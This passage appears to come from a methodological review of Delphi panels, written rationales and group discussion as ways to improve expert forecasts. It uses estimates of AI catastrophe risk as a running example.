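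Farrell (2011) replied in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* that the students themselves had gained from the exchange. The identity from the first section, which holds for logarithms too, shows why. If the group's error stays about the same and the spread falls, the average member's error must fall. How far it falls is easy to calculate. If everyone moves a fraction *a* of the way to the mean, then

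average individual squared error = squared error of the group mean + (1 − *a*)² × variance of the first answers.

An expert who moves 30% of the way toward the panel's central estimate at each revision is being rather cautious. But if everyone does this, one revision leaves only 49% of the variance, and four leave about 6%. Five rounds, which allow four revisions, can therefore remove nearly all of a panel's disagreement without anyone making a large concession in any one round.

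Farrell's point also weakens the conclusion that Lorenz and colleagues drew about confidence. They describe the increase as a psychological trap because the group had not improved. But they had asked the students how sure they were of their own answers, which were on average closer to the truth than before, so some increase in confidence was reasonable. It would be a mistake only if the students, or somebody reading their answers, became more confident in the group's estimate.

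The finding that the group did not gain is also uncertain. Each condition had only 24 group results, so the experiment could have missed a gain as small as Dalkey's. The group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the mean. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to a lucky choice of statistic. The mean of all first guesses about murders was 838 and the median was 170, while the true number was 198. Most students had guessed too low, so seeing the inflated mean moved their guesses in the right direction. Similarly, one of the groups that improved most at RAND had seen means instead of medians. Dalkey noted that its members tended to guess too low, and wasn't sure how much of the gain was due to this.

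Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, were surprised by the Lorenz result because earlier work had found that people became more accurate after receiving statistics or arguments as feedback. Their experiment let people talk, so it belongs with the evidence on discussion.

### Who holds firm

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested the idea behind the theory of errors in an online experiment with more than a thousand people. Participants made an estimate, saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, and revised their own. In some groups everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one central person was connected to everyone else.

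When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's mean became more accurate because people with better first answers revised them less, as Dalkey had found among his holdouts. Their answers therefore counted for more in the new mean. In the centralised groups, the mean moved towards the central person's answer, so it became more or less accurate depending on whether that answer lay in the direction of the truth.

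A Delphi panel that sees only a median is like a network in which everyone is equally connected, since no member's estimate stands out. A panel on AI risk may not work that way, even if the estimates are anonymous. If a famous researcher has published a probability of catastrophe, all the members may know it, which in effect puts him at the centre of the network whether or not he is on the panel.

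People tend to hold on to their own estimates, whether or not they are right. In psychologists' experiments on this, a judge makes an estimate, sees an adviser's, and gives a final answer. If the judge first says 100, the adviser says 200 and the judge ends up at 130, the judge has given the advice a weight of 30%. If the two were equally skilled and made independent errors, 150 would be the best answer on average. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that judges gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. Their explanation was that judges know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's.

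Discounting other people's estimates reduces accuracy more for someone on a panel than for someone with one adviser. If 12 experts are equally good and make independent errors, each should move 11/12 of the way to the mean of the other 11, but hardly anyone will. Individual members will therefore be less accurate than they could be, though the panel's mean will be just as accurate if they all discount equally.

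Seeing other people's numbers can also make people look for the reasons behind them. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, studied three surveys in which doctors, nurses and patients rated the importance of outcomes in cancer trials. Between rounds, respondents saw how others had scored each outcome, as a histogram or as percentages. The surveys asked people who changed a score to explain why, and 357 of the 967 participants gave a total of 2,298 reasons.

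The most common reason, at 23%, was having had time to reflect, which needs no feedback. The next, at 21%, was what the researchers call vicarious thinking, meaning respondents tried to see an outcome's importance from someone else's point of view. About two thirds of these reasons mentioned other participants' scores. Health professionals gave such reasons far more often than patients did, and the scores they mentioned were mostly patients'. For example, a surgeon who sees that patients rate a side effect as critical can consider what it is like to live with it.

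Some of this vicarious thinking is probably conformity. Half of the people who mentioned others' scores didn't say whose scores had influenced them or how. These are also people's own accounts of their motives, and because the surveys had no right answers, nobody can say whether vicarious thinking made the scores better. It does resemble how the perfect reasoners in the previous section ask what a colleague must have seen. But the surgeon knows who gave the scores and roughly what their lives are like, whereas an AI forecaster who sees an anonymous 40% can only imagine arguments for it that she already knows, and these have failed to convince her.

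### When numbers spread an error

Seeing other people's numbers before making a forecast can make the average forecast less accurate. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings and could look at other people's forecasts before making their own. Users who saw more of these forecasts relied less on their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average became less accurate because it included less of what each user knew separately. The website later hid other people's forecasts from users until they had made their own.

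As in the Lorenz experiment, individual and group accuracy diverged, but here the group became less accurate. The order of events may explain the difference. The organiser of a Delphi study still has the first-round average if the second round is less accurate, whereas nobody could recover what Estimize users would have forecast alone.

The choice of statistic can also do harm. Suppose that on the panel of 12 from the first section, one member puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, ten put it at 1%, and one at 40%. The median is 1% and the mean is about 4.2%. If the organiser sends back the median, the ten will seem to be in the middle, but if the organiser sends back the mean, they will seem to be too low by a factor of four. The students in Zürich had guessed too low, so seeing an inflated mean happened to help them. Nobody knows whether the ten are too low, too high or right.

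The most worrying case is an error that many people share and feel sure about. Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, had 52 students answer five questions ten times each. Between answers, students saw the previous answers of the people they were connected to. Each question had one right option, one wrong option and "I am not sure". A right answer earned 10 tokens, "I am not sure" earned 6 and a wrong answer earned nothing, so choosing an answer had a higher expected reward than "I am not sure" only if the student was more than 60% confident in it.

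The researchers call a question difficult if few people get it right at first, and tricky if many people get it wrong at first instead of admitting they aren't sure. The trickiest question was the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Another question was about as difficult but much less tricky, because people who didn't know the answer knew they didn't. How well a group did in the end depended strongly on how tricky the question was.

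Students who began with the right answer gave it about 90% of the time from then on. By the tenth answer, about half of those who began unsure were right, compared with only about a quarter of those who began with the wrong answer. Confident mistakes therefore lasted, and other students could see and copy them. Students who saw nobody else's answers didn't improve much over ten attempts, so the learning came from other people. The percentages are rough because there were only 52 students and five questions.

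In Dalkey's and Becker's experiments, the people who held firm knew more on average. On a tricky question, many of those who hold firm are wrong, so the process that usually improves the group's answer makes it worse. Numeric feedback is therefore most useful when members' errors are scattered and the less informed know that they are less informed, and least useful when many of the experts share a mistaken idea.

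Most AI elicitations ask for a probability and don't let experts answer "I am not sure". An expert with no idea whether AI will cause a catastrophe may write 10% because it seems modest, and her guess then counts as much towards the median as the estimate of someone who has worked on the question for years.

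## Does adding written reasons make the answers more accurate?

A panel member who sees only the median can't tell whether the others know something she doesn't, but she might learn this from their written reasons. To test whether reasons help, researchers have to change what people see between rounds while keeping the questions, the people and the number of rounds the same. They can add reasons to the median, replace the median with reasons, or compare either kind of feedback with none. An organiser who already plans to send out the median needs to know what reasons add to it, which experimenters have rarely tested.

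### Reasons added to a median

Best tested this in 1974 in an experiment on estimates for marketing decisions. According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, a Delphi group that saw its members' reasons along with the median and range of their estimates was more accurate than a group that saw only the median and range. But a group can also do better because it happens to include one or two people who know the subject. These people would probably also write the best reasons, which would make reasons look more useful than they are in an ordinary panel.

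Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, who wrote that paper, used Best's result to suggest that Lorenz's students in Zürich may have gained so little as groups because they needed reasons as well as numbers. This is a conjecture, since nobody gave the Zürich students reasons.

At RAND in 1970, Dalkey and colleagues tried two changes to the usual feedback, which was the median and quartiles of the group's answers. Two groups answered 20 general-information questions and could revise their answers after the feedback. One variation gave people individual percentiles, which place an answer among the others more exactly, but accuracy was no better than with the median and quartiles alone. The other variation added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles. This produced the gain in accuracy mentioned in the previous section, and people also changed more of their answers. Dalkey and colleagues took this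 to mean that a new fact gives people a stronger motive to revise.

The two results are consistent, because a more detailed picture of the same answers doesn't help someone who can't tell which end of the distribution is right, but a fact about the subject does. A rationale can contain such a fact, but it is usually a less reliable source. The RAND staff chose a fact they knew to be true and relevant, whereas a panel member picks her own facts, may have them wrong, and uses them to defend a figure she has already given. The experiment therefore suggests what a rationale can do at its best. Because it had only two groups, the statistical test can show that the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but not how much the gain would vary between panels.

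### Reasons instead of a median

In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Rowe and Wright asked participants to forecast economic and political events, then forecast them again. Between rounds, some people saw the means and medians of the group's forecasts, some saw other members' reasons without any averages, and some saw neither. This repeated-measures design let the researchers track how each person's judgments changed.

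Accuracy rose in all three conditions, including the one without feedback, so reasons can't explain the whole gain among the people who read them. Dalkey's students had not improved by thinking again, but they were answering almanac questions. Someone forecasting a political event may remember a relevant development between rounds, while a student who doesn't know how many telephones there are in Africa is unlikely to think of anything new.

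The gain was largest among people who saw reasons. They changed fewer forecasts than people in the other two conditions, but only their changes tended to improve accuracy. Suppose that people who see a median change 40 of 100 forecasts, improving 22 and worsening 18, for a net gain of 4. People who see reasons change only 20, but improve 15 and worsen 5, for a net gain of 10. In this example, an organiser who judged feedback by how much opinion moved would choose the median, although reasons produced the larger gain in accuracy.

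We would expect this pattern if reasons help people tell whether they are far from the truth or only far from the group. A median pulls everyone who is far from it toward it, including those who are right. A person who reads weak arguments for the majority's forecast has grounds to keep her own. Rowe and Wright concluded that their results generally supported the theory of errors, which holds that a panel improves when its less accurate members change their forecasts most.

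The reasons condition probably had only a modest lead, though, since Rowe and Wright describe the outcomes of the three procedures as similar, even if people reached them in different ways. Their experiment also gave people reasons in place of averages, so it doesn't show whether people who receive both will be as selective as those who saw only reasons, or will follow the median as the others did.

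*Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) compared the same kinds of feedback again. According to Gürçay and her colleagues, both statistics and arguments made judgments more accurate than no feedback did. This supports feedback in general more strongly than the 1996 result, in which people who received none had also improved, but it does not favour reasons over numbers.

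### Football forecasts

Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, studied how people revise forecasts of Australian rules football. People who had been less confident in their forecasts were more likely to change them.

The researchers scored the forecasts against the expectations of expert sports pundits rather than the match results. This is sensible because a good forecast can fail when a weaker team gets lucky, and luck plays a large part in a few dozen matches. The pundits' view is a steadier measure of what a well-informed person would have expected beforehand. But it is a poor standard for distinguishing learning from conformity. If the panel and the pundits shared a prejudice in favour of a famous club, a member who gave up a sound dissenting forecast to agree with them would have counted as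 more accurate. Scoring a panel's AI forecasts against the opinions of well-known researchers would raise the same problem.

### Two panels with no right answer

Experiments with working experts often concern priorities or policies, which have no true value against which to measure accuracy. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, ran an experiment within a real Delphi study in which experts rated items to help rank research domains in landscape architecture. In the second round, experts received either summary statistics and rationales or rationales only.

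More experts dropped out when they received both rationales and statistics than when they received only rationales. How far experts changed their opinions did not differ between the two conditions, but agreement developed differently on one of the questionnaire's two sections, mainly because it fell among experts who had read only rationales. Meijering and Tobi suggest that rationales may increase disagreement. In the third round, the experts said they preferred both kinds of feedback, although they tended to find rationales somewhat more useful than statistics.

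A fall in agreement would disappoint a committee that has to write a guideline, but for a forecast it could be good or bad, since people who had agreed by accident might have discovered a real difference. The higher dropout in the group that saw statistics as well as reasons also complicates the comparison, because Delphi studies tend to lose their dissenters first. If that happened here, the group kept its agreement partly by losing the people who disagreed. The experiment had no group that saw statistics alone, so it shows the effect of adding numbers to reasons but not the effect of adding reasons to numbers.

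Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori (2016), in *Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds*, studied a panel assessing reforms of agricultural and forestry policy. Everyone received numbers and arguments from the previous round. Members tended to change their opinion when the majority disagreed with them. Those who responded in extreme terms to the arguments kept their original view. Representatives of interest groups kept their original view more often than members from government, research or non-governmental organisations. Age, gender and education did not help explain who changed their opinion.

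Since nobody on this panel received numbers without arguments, the study can't show that the arguments made anybody more stubborn. Someone with strong convictions would react strongly to arguments and refuse to move whatever she had read. For a forecast, it matters more that the interest groups didn't move, because a bloc that holds firm pulls the panel's average towards its own view. If three members of a twelve-person panel work for AI companies and put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, while the other nine say 10%, the mean is 7.75%. If the nine then move halfway to this mean and the three don't move, the new mean is about 6.9%. Three campaigners who held firm at 60% would pull the mean up instead. In either case the panel's estimate changes without any new evidence, and the change is an improvement only if the members who held firm were closer to the truth.

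### Prepared answers

A difficulty with all these experiments is that a whole panel counts as only one observation. In a 2023 paper on opinion change, Bolger and colleagues propose a way around this, called the simulated group response paradigm. The researchers first collect answers and reasons from one set of people. They then recruit different people, who each answer a question alone, read a selection of the collected answers and reasons, and may revise. Each participant has the same experience as in a two-round Delphi, but the researchers choose the reading beforehand and participants can't influence each other, so each one counts as a separate observation. Comparing five-person and nine-person panels would take 840 people with real panels, but this design needs 120, plus up to about 60 to supply the answers.

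Bolger and colleagues used it to study the effects of panel size and of variety in the reasons. They recruited everyone through Prolific, an online platform. Thirty people answered ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and gave three reasons for each answer. In the main experiment, 252 other people answered the same questions, gave a reason, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They then read 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 prepared answers, each with a reason, presented as coming from the other members of their panel. For half of the participants, everyone on the same side gave a version of one reason, while for the other half each side gave three different reasons. Two thirds of the prepared answers always contradicted the participant's own.

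Participants rarely changed their answers, altering just over one in ten even in the condition with the most changes. They changed answers less often in panels of ten than in panels of seven, then more often as the panels grew to 19. The researchers guess, but did not test, that people in small panels weighed the arguments, those in medium-sized panels had too much to read, and those in large panels stopped reading and looked at how many people chose each answer. Neither the size of the panel nor the variety of reasons had a detectable effect on how much accuracy improved. The researchers measured improvement by scoring each participant +1 for every change from a wrong answer to a right one and −1 for every change from right to wrong, and the two kinds of change roughly cancelled out.

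The fixed majority makes this result easier to interpret. Most of the prepared answers contradicted the participant whatever she had said, so the majority was no evidence about which answer was right. It was usually wrong, because on eight of the ten questions most participants had begun with the right answer. If two thirds of the participants begin with the right answer and everybody then follows the majority, only one third end with it. In a real panel the majority's view carries some information, which the researchers had in effect removed here. Any net gain therefore had to come from the content of the reasons or from people thinking again.

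There is slight evidence that participants who were wrong were more likely to change their answers. For example, if 168 of the 252 participants began with the right answer to a question and 12 people changed in each direction, 14% of the 84 who were wrong would have changed, but only 7% of those who were right. When most people are right to begin with, equal numbers of good and bad changes mean that those who were wrong changed at a higher rate, as the theory of errors requires, but there were too few of them to produce a net gain. The difference may not be due to the reasons, however, because people who had guessed may be readier to change their answers whatever they read.

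The yes-or-no scoring also misses some learning. Someone who is 90% sure an event will happen and drops to 55% after reading the reasons against it has not changed her answer, so she scores zero on the researchers' measure. If the event does not happen, her Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.30. Most elicitations on AI risk ask for probabilities, so panel members can respond to a good argument by changing their estimates without switching sides.

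The experiment has two further limits. Every participant read the reasons, so the effect of reasons can't be isolated by comparing these participants with people who saw only the count of answers. Participants also read prepared answers instead of exchanging them with real colleagues, so the design measures individual accuracy but not the accuracy of a panel's combined estimate.

Of the eight studies in the table, only the first four, which are also the oldest, varied the reasons, facts or statistics that people saw and compared their accuracy with that of people who had not seen them.

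| Study | Task | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalkey and colleagues, 1970 | 20 general-information questions | Median and quartiles compared with percentiles, or with a relevant fact added | No gain from percentiles; more accuracy and more changed answers with a fact |
| Best, 1974 | Estimates for marketing decisions | Median and range, with or without reasons | More accurate with reasons |
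| *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, 1996 | Forecasts of economic and political events | Nothing, averages, or reasons | More accurate in all three conditions, most with reasons |
| *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, 2005 | Judgments in Delphi-like groups | Nothing, statistics, or arguments | Statistics and arguments each better than nothing |
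| Bolger and colleagues, 2011 | Australian rules football | Delphi rounds with reasons | Less confident members changed their forecasts more often; pundits as the standard |
| Meijering and Tobi, 2016 | Ratings in landscape architecture | Reasons, with or without statistics | No true value; more dropout with statistics, less agreement with reasons alone |
| Makkonen and colleagues, 2016 | Reforms of farm and forestry policy | Numbers and arguments for everyone | No true value; members moved when the majority stood elsewhere |
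| Bolger and colleagues, 2023 | Ten yes-or-no forecasts, 252 people | Reasons for everyone, from 6 to 18 prepared peers | Panel size affected how often people changed, not how much they improved |

### Why good reasons often fail to persuade

Yaniv and Kleinberger thought that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's. If that were the whole explanation, people who read the adviser's reasons would stop discounting the advice. The 2023 participants read a reason beside every answer and still kept about nine in ten of their own answers. Reasons do seem to have some influence, though. Bolger and colleagues cite an experiment by Von Swol and Sniezek, published in 2005, in which people accepted advice much more readily when it came with reasons, and more so when the reasons were written than when they were given in person. But accepting more advice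 improves accuracy only if the advice is good.

One explanation is predecisional information distortion, the tendency to judge new arguments by whether they suit the answer one already prefers. A participant who has just answered "yes" finds the reasons for "yes" a little stronger and those for "no" a little weaker. In the 2023 experiment, people who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, changed their answers more often. In the researchers' regression, ten more points on the scale raised the odds of a change by about 30%. These people were more open to both good and bad arguments, and they did not improve more than the others.

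The size of the majority also matters, but it can obscure the effect of reasons. Bolger and colleagues suspect that a majority larger than two to one would have led more of their participants to change their answers, and they are probably right, given how the policy experts in Makkonen's study behaved. But it would then be hard to tell whether the arguments or the number of people making them had persuaded participants. Bolger and Wright (2011) reviewed the relevant social psychology in *Improving the Delphi process* and concluded that consensus strongly influences a Delphi panel's final answer, and can make it less accurate when a minority has a valid point.

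Confidence might help people decide whom to believe if those who knew more were also more confident, but Gürçay and colleagues note that studies have found only a weak connection between the two. Bolger and Wright warn that a panel may treat a member's confidence as a mark of status even when it doesn't reflect expertise. The football forecasters who lacked confidence changed their answers more often, but Bolger and colleagues found no such pattern in 2023. Their participants were on average just over 77% confident before they read anything. That was probably too high, since between a fifth and a half of first answers were wrong on nine of the ten questions, and overconfident people have little reason to read on. Bolger and colleagues also didn't show participants how confident their supposed colleagues were, so nobody could defer to someone more confident.

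Rowe and Wright also studied these personal traits in 1996. They asked participants how confident they were, how expert they thought themselves, and how desirable they found the outcomes they were forecasting, then compared the answers with participants' accuracy and willingness to change their forecasts. Some measures were more useful than others for choosing a panel in advance. The question about desirability is also relevant to AI forecasting, where many experts have built their careers on a technology they hope will turn out well, or on warnings that it may not.

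Reasons can also fail to persuade because they are poor. Bolger and colleagues consider the reasons they used in 2023 quite persuasive, especially compared with those that members of real Delphi panels, such as the football panel, sometimes write. A line such as "they usually win at home" gives a reader little information. Bolger and Wright therefore advise organisers to ask for rich reasoning and to send it back in a form that makes members evaluate every opinion, including unpopular ones. They add that people who are more involved and motivated discount others' opinions less.

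Better-written reasons would not solve the problem completely, because an argument can be persuasive and wrong. On one of the ten 2023 questions, many more people switched from the right answer to the wrong one than the reverse. This can happen even to careful readers. Strong evidence usually leads people towards the right answer when they estimate a quantity that already exists, but a forecast based on the best available argument can still be wrong, because the less likely outcome sometimes happens. Ten questions are too few for such bad luck to average out.

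The participants in most of these experiments also had little to tell each other. Members of the public who answer questions about international politics have mostly read the same news, and the theory of how evidence overlaps predicts that reasons add least in such a case. The variety of reasons in the 2023 experiment partly tests this, because three different arguments for an answer should carry more weight than one argument in several wordings. On average, participants changed their answers no more often when the reasons varied. They may have learnt nothing from the additional arguments, or failed to notice when others were repeating themselves, as people did in the experiments on the illusion of consensus. In their review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright found that panels of experts tend to gain more from the method than panels of novices. They also criticised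 laboratory studies for often failing to control either the panel's expertise or the kind of feedback.

The participants also had little time. In the 2023 experiment's online survey, participants in the smallest panel each read 60 reasons over ten questions, and those in the largest read 180. The experts in the first Delphi exercise had about a week between questionnaires. A busy reader is likely to rely on the quickest available cue, the number of people on each side, which a median would have given her without any reasons.

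### No effect found, or a small one

The null results concern other questions, so a roughly even count of positive and null results doesn't mean that reasons help about half of the time. Meijering and Tobi found no difference in how far opinions moved, and could not measure accuracy. In 2023, Bolger and colleagues found that neither panel size nor variety had an effect on improvement, but everybody in their experiment saw reasons.

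Even a true null result can mean two different things. The researchers may have measured the effect precisely and found it to be close to zero, or they may have measured it so roughly that a large effect could have escaped them. The difference depends on the number of independent observations. Suppose that an experiment gives one kind of feedback to *n* panels and another kind to *n* others, and that the average errors come out exactly equal. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference then still extends to about

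1.96 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

standard deviations on either side of zero, where the standard deviation describes how much the errors of panels vary. With ten panels of each kind, this is about 0.9. A gain large enough to lift an average panel above four fifths of the others would be consistent with the result. With 60 panels of each kind the interval extends to 0.36, and to bring it down to 0.1 the researchers would need about 770 panels of each kind. If the panels had twelve members, that would take more than 18,000 people. No experiment that compares reasons with numbers has come anywhere near this size, so none can show that the effect of reasons on group accuracy is negligible. By the same arithmetic, small experiments that do find a gain, such as Best's, tend to overstate it, since only a large difference stands out from so much noise.

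In the 2023 experiment, people changed at most just over one answer in ten, so the prepared answers and reasons together can't have raised or lowered individual accuracy by much more than ten percentage points in any condition. The gains and losses nearly cancelled. We can also put a rough limit on how much members of the public benefited from seeing three reasons instead of one when answering yes-or-no questions. If each participant changes about one answer, for better or worse, the standard deviation of the scores is about one answer. With 126 people on each side of the comparison, the confidence interval extends about a quarter of an answer either way, so a difference that isn't statistically significant can hardly be larger than half an answer out of ten. We can infer little from this about specialists who hold different evidence.

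Gene Rowe and George Wright co-wrote the 2023 paper nearly three decades after their own comparison of reasons with statistics, and it still lists the type and form of feedback between rounds among the practical questions that laboratory evidence has not settled. The prepared-answer design would make the missing experiment fairly cheap. Researchers could draw each participant's set of peers at random from the collected answers, so that the majority was as informative as in a real panel. One group would see no peer answers, another only the answers, and a third the answers with their reasons. At 60 participants a group, the number that Bolger and colleagues calculated for their comparison of panel sizes, the experiment would need 180 people, plus a few dozen to write the reasons. If participants gave probabilities, the researchers could also score changes too small to alter a yes-or-no answer.

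## When does live discussion beat averaging separate estimates?

Unlike readers of a written rationale, experts in a live discussion can ask a colleague what he meant or tell him that his figure is out of date, and he can answer. This should make reasons more useful than they are in a Delphi summary, although it also restores the influence of dominant talkers. The benchmark is still the average of the experts' independent estimates.

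### Ninety seconds of chat

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron designed the experiment in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* in response to Lorenz's finding that groups did not gain from members seeing each other's numbers. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 numerical questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building, and each student answered every question twice. Each of the three conditions had 92 to 96 people. In one, people worked alone throughout. In the other two, they answered alone, discussed the question for 90 seconds on a chat page in groups of 8 to 10, and answered again alone. One chat condition paid members for their own accuracy and the other for the accuracy of their group's median, but the type of payment made no consistent difference.

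People who discussed the questions by chat improved significantly on 12 of the 16, both when they were paid for their own accuracy and when they were paid for their group's. People who worked alone did not improve significantly on any. On the height of the tallest building (2,723 feet), the median error fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148 among chatters paid for their own accuracy, but only from 1,770 to 1,673 among people working alone. Chatters also did better than people working alone on 69% of the questions according to the paper's text, although its table shows 10 of 16, or 63%, in each chat condition. Chatters' answers moved closer together on 81% of the questions when they were paid for their own accuracy and on 88% when they were paid for their group's.

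These gains can't be credited to reasons, because the chat page also displayed every member's first estimate and confidence rating. The researchers' own model of the process contains no reasons at all. If a member of a group of *n* people expects to do better than *c* of the others, the model says that

second estimate = (*c* ÷ *n*) × own first estimate + (1 − *c* ÷ *n*) × median of the group's first estimates.

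Someone in a group of ten who expects to beat four others therefore moves 60% of the way to the median. Estimates calculated this way were more accurate than the first estimates on 94% of the questions. People could have gotten much of their improvement from the table alone, without the conversation.

The chat transcripts add a little support for this reading. Three raters categorized each line of chat from 15 groups. Groups did better when members stated more estimates or changed their estimates, and worse when members asked for an expert or questioned a claim. Offering information that others might not know had no detectable effect. But the comments explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, and agreement between the raters was only fair.

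The before-and-after tests in the paper also use each person's own error, which tends to fall whenever answers converge, so they don't show whether the group's median improved. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) reanalyzed the data and compared each group's mean before and after the chat. The mean moved closer to the truth in 55% of cases, which could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The experiment is therefore good evidence that chatting made individuals more accurate, but weak evidence that it improved on an average of their first answers.

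### Who does the talking

Becker and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. When people just exchange numbers, they can gain extra influence only by being stubborn. In a conversation, they can also gain it by being persuasive or talking a lot, and the group's mean then moves towards their estimates. If influential people are no more accurate than others, the chance that this shift makes the mean more accurate is roughly the share of members whose first estimates are on the same side of the mean as the truth.

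They tested this with 4,000 people in groups of 20. Each group answered one question, such as how much money a crowdfunding campaign had raised. Half the groups chatted for three minutes. The other half spent the same time looking at a list of each other's answers and revising their own. The researchers chose the questions so that the majority would be on the wrong side of the mean about as often as on the right side. The table shows how often the group's mean improved.

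| | All groups | Most members on the truth's side of the mean | Most members on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 54% | 69% | 40% |
| Numbers only | 45% | 49% | 44% |

Neither chatting nor exchanging numbers helped reliably overall. Chat helped when the majority was on the same side of the mean as the truth and tended to harm when it wasn't. The majority's position made little difference to groups that exchanged numbers. Chatting groups were also more likely to improve if their most talkative member had started on the same side as the truth, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones.

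In the earlier panel of 12, the mean is about 4.2% because one member puts the probability of catastrophe at 40%. The other 11 are all below the mean. If the panel talks, its most influential member will probably be one of those 11, and the mean will fall. The lower mean is an improvement if the true risk is less than 4.2% and probably a mistake if it is more, but the organiser can't tell which.

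A mean is also easy to beat when a single estimate has pulled it far from the rest. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Unequal influence tended to improve a group's mean when the first estimates included a few very large ones, and to make it worse when they didn't. When estimates are skewed in this way, almost any member who gains influence will pull the mean back towards the typical estimate. But an organiser can achieve much the same with an average that is less sensitive to extreme values.

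Ioannou, Madirolas and colleagues (2018), in *Adolescents show collective intelligence*, compared discussion with averaging separate estimates. Adolescents in groups of three each guessed the number of sweets in a jar, then talked and agreed on an answer. The agreed answers were more accurate than the members' separate guesses, but no more accurate than the geometric mean of those guesses.

### Several small conversations

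The best-known evidence in favour of discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017). Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people in the audience at a public event in Buenos Aires eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Each person first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question. Groups of five then had a minute to agree on an answer to each of four of these questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

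The researchers had complete answers from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first guesses. Answering a second time doesn't explain this on its own, because on questions the groups hadn't discussed, averages of second answers were less than 3% better than averages of first answers. The groups' answers were more accurate than those produced by seven simple ways of combining their members' first guesses, including the mean and the median, though the researchers did not try the geometric mean.

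However, the agreed answer of a single group was no better than the average of its five members' first guesses, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of their ten members'. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged three or more groups. Discussion had reduced the error that groups had in common, but it had also pushed the groups further apart from each other. If *b* is the error that all groups share and *v* is the variance of their answers around it, then the average of *k* separate groups has an expected squared error of

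*b*² + *v* ÷ *k*.

Suppose that, before discussion, the error shared by all groups is 10 and the variance between groups' averages is 20. One group then has an expected squared error of 120, and the average of four groups has 105. If discussion cuts the shared error to 6 but raises the variance to 84, one group still has an expected squared error of 120, but the average of four has only 57. An organiser would therefore see a large benefit from discussion if the experts were split into four panels, but none if the same experts formed a single panel.

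The same effect appeared in the answers people gave alone after the discussion. Averages of these answers had 26% less error when each person came from a different group than when people came from the same groups. Five members of one group had heard the same conversation and shifted their answers in similar ways, so they provided less independent information than five people from separate conversations.

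### Combining numbers or splitting the problem

In a smaller laboratory version of the experiment, participants told Navajas and colleagues that they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, and had relied less on averaging, though people aren't always good judges of how they reached an answer. Some of the same researchers later examined the conversations themselves in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026).

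Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres high. They could drop the extremes and average the other two guesses, which gives 350. Or they could ignore their guesses and reason that the tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building with 3.5-metre storeys, which also gives 350. The researchers call this second procedure collective Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for estimating quantities by splitting them into parts and making a rough guess at each.

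In the first study, 125 groups of four discussed questions in chatrooms for up to five minutes each. A group's agreed answer was more accurate than the average of its members' first guesses, with a mean error of 0.72 on a standardised scale, against 1.18 for the average. This is a better result for single groups than the one from Buenos Aires, perhaps because the groups had five minutes instead of one. Ten raters judged how much each group had combined its first guesses and how much it had split up the problem. Groups that split up the problem more had smaller errors, although the correlation was weak (−0.20). Their first guesses had been no better than those of other groups.

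The second study tested whether splitting the problem caused the improvement. The researchers told 30 groups to share their first estimates and combine them however they liked, and 30 others to split each problem into smaller estimates and calculate the answer from them. The groups that split the problem made smaller errors (p = 0.039). On average, their agreed answers were more accurate than 73% of their members' first estimates, compared with 63% for the groups that combined first estimates.

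This advantage is small and uncertain. It was about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.61. The test also treated each conversation as a separate observation, although each group held several, so the result looks more certain than it is. The accuracy comparison covered only 60 of the 90 conversations in the splitting condition and 69 of the 89 in the other. If the missing conversations mostly ended without an answer or with a wild one, leaving them out may have favoured the groups that split the problem.

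In the third study, 80 people worked in groups of four to split problems into parts, and 80 others did so alone, writing out their reasoning. Those in groups gave more accurate individual answers. They also used more phrases such as "too much" and "too little", which suggests they were correcting each other's intermediate guesses. But the tests again compared only individual errors. Four people who worked alone and then averaged their answers might have done as well as a group of four, and the study doesn't report that comparison.

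A panel could split the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same way, for example into the chance that someone builds a sufficiently capable system, the chance that it escapes control, and the chance that nobody stops it in time. Splitting helps people estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower because they know more about storeys than about the height of towers. Experts on AI may know as little about the steps as about the whole, but they would at least discover which step they disagreed about.

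### Meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and markets

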